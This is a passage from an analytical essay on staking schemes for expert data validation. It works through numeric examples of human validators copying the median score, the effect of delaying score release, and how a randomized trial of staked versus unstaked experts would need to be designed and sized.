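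Honest validators rarely give identical scores, so some usually end up away from the median and are penalized. A validator who copies the median avoids this penalty without doing any work. Suppose four validators hold equal stakes under the full penalty. Three honest validators give the first of two services 70, 60 and 50 points out of 100, and a copier gives it 60. The copier earns 26.3 percent of the pool, while the honest validators average 24.6 percent.

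Delaying the release of scores makes copying riskier, because the copier has to rely on old ones. Suppose the first service gets worse, and the honest validators now give it 40, 30 and 20 points. The copier still gives it 60:

| What the copier has | Copier's share | Average honest share |
|---|---|---|
| The current median | 26.3% | 24.6% |
| An old median, after quality has changed | 21.6% | 26.1% |

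The remedy works only if quality changes during the delay. If the services stay the same, the old median is as good as the new one, and the copier still earns 26.3 percent without evaluating anything. A longer delay gives quality more time to change, but it also delays information honest participants need. A panel that judges each correction once has no earlier scores to copy, so ordinary sealed voting is enough to stop direct copying.

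Lui and Sun don't estimate how many validators copied, and their performance measure couldn't identify copiers, because a successful copier matches the median and looks like an excellent validator. Lui and Sun suggest that paying validators more for agreement would further discourage copying, but in the example it would encourage copying, because the copier agrees with the consensus more closely than two of the three people doing the work.

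### The missing comparison

The most direct test of staking would compare experts who risk a deposit with similar experts who don't, on corrections whose quality someone later establishes independently. Sapien's trial announcements give no results for an unstaked group, Reppo reports no accuracy figures, and Lui and Sun's data contain no independently established answers. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to payment rules and scored their forecasts against real outcomes, but they offered prizes and took no deposits.

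Sapien is now in a good position to run this test because it supports projects with and without collateral. It would have to assign experts to the two modes at random, since buyers may choose collateral for their hardest or most valuable work, which could skew a comparison of existing projects. Both groups would need the same corrections and rubric, and no one whose pay depends on the reference answers should see them. An independent team should choose the items and score the results, because Sapien sells one of the products under test.

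The trial would also need to be much larger than the lesion run. With 154 items in each group and accuracy near 72 percent, a difference of up to 10 percentage points could be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 70 to 75 percent, the researchers would need about 1,250 independent judgements in each group, which a niche field might take years to produce.

Accuracy alone could still mislead, because contributors can raise it by withholding corrections. Suppose the unstaked group submits 100 corrections, of which 70 are right, including 20 that few specialists would have recognised. The staked group submits 60, of which 51 are right, including two of the unfamiliar kind. The staked group's accuracy is higher, at 85 percent compared with 70, but the developer receives 19 fewer right corrections from it, including 18 fewer of the unfamiliar kind. The researchers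 would therefore have to follow everyone they assigned to each group, including people who refused to pay the deposit, and ask them privately which corrections they withheld.
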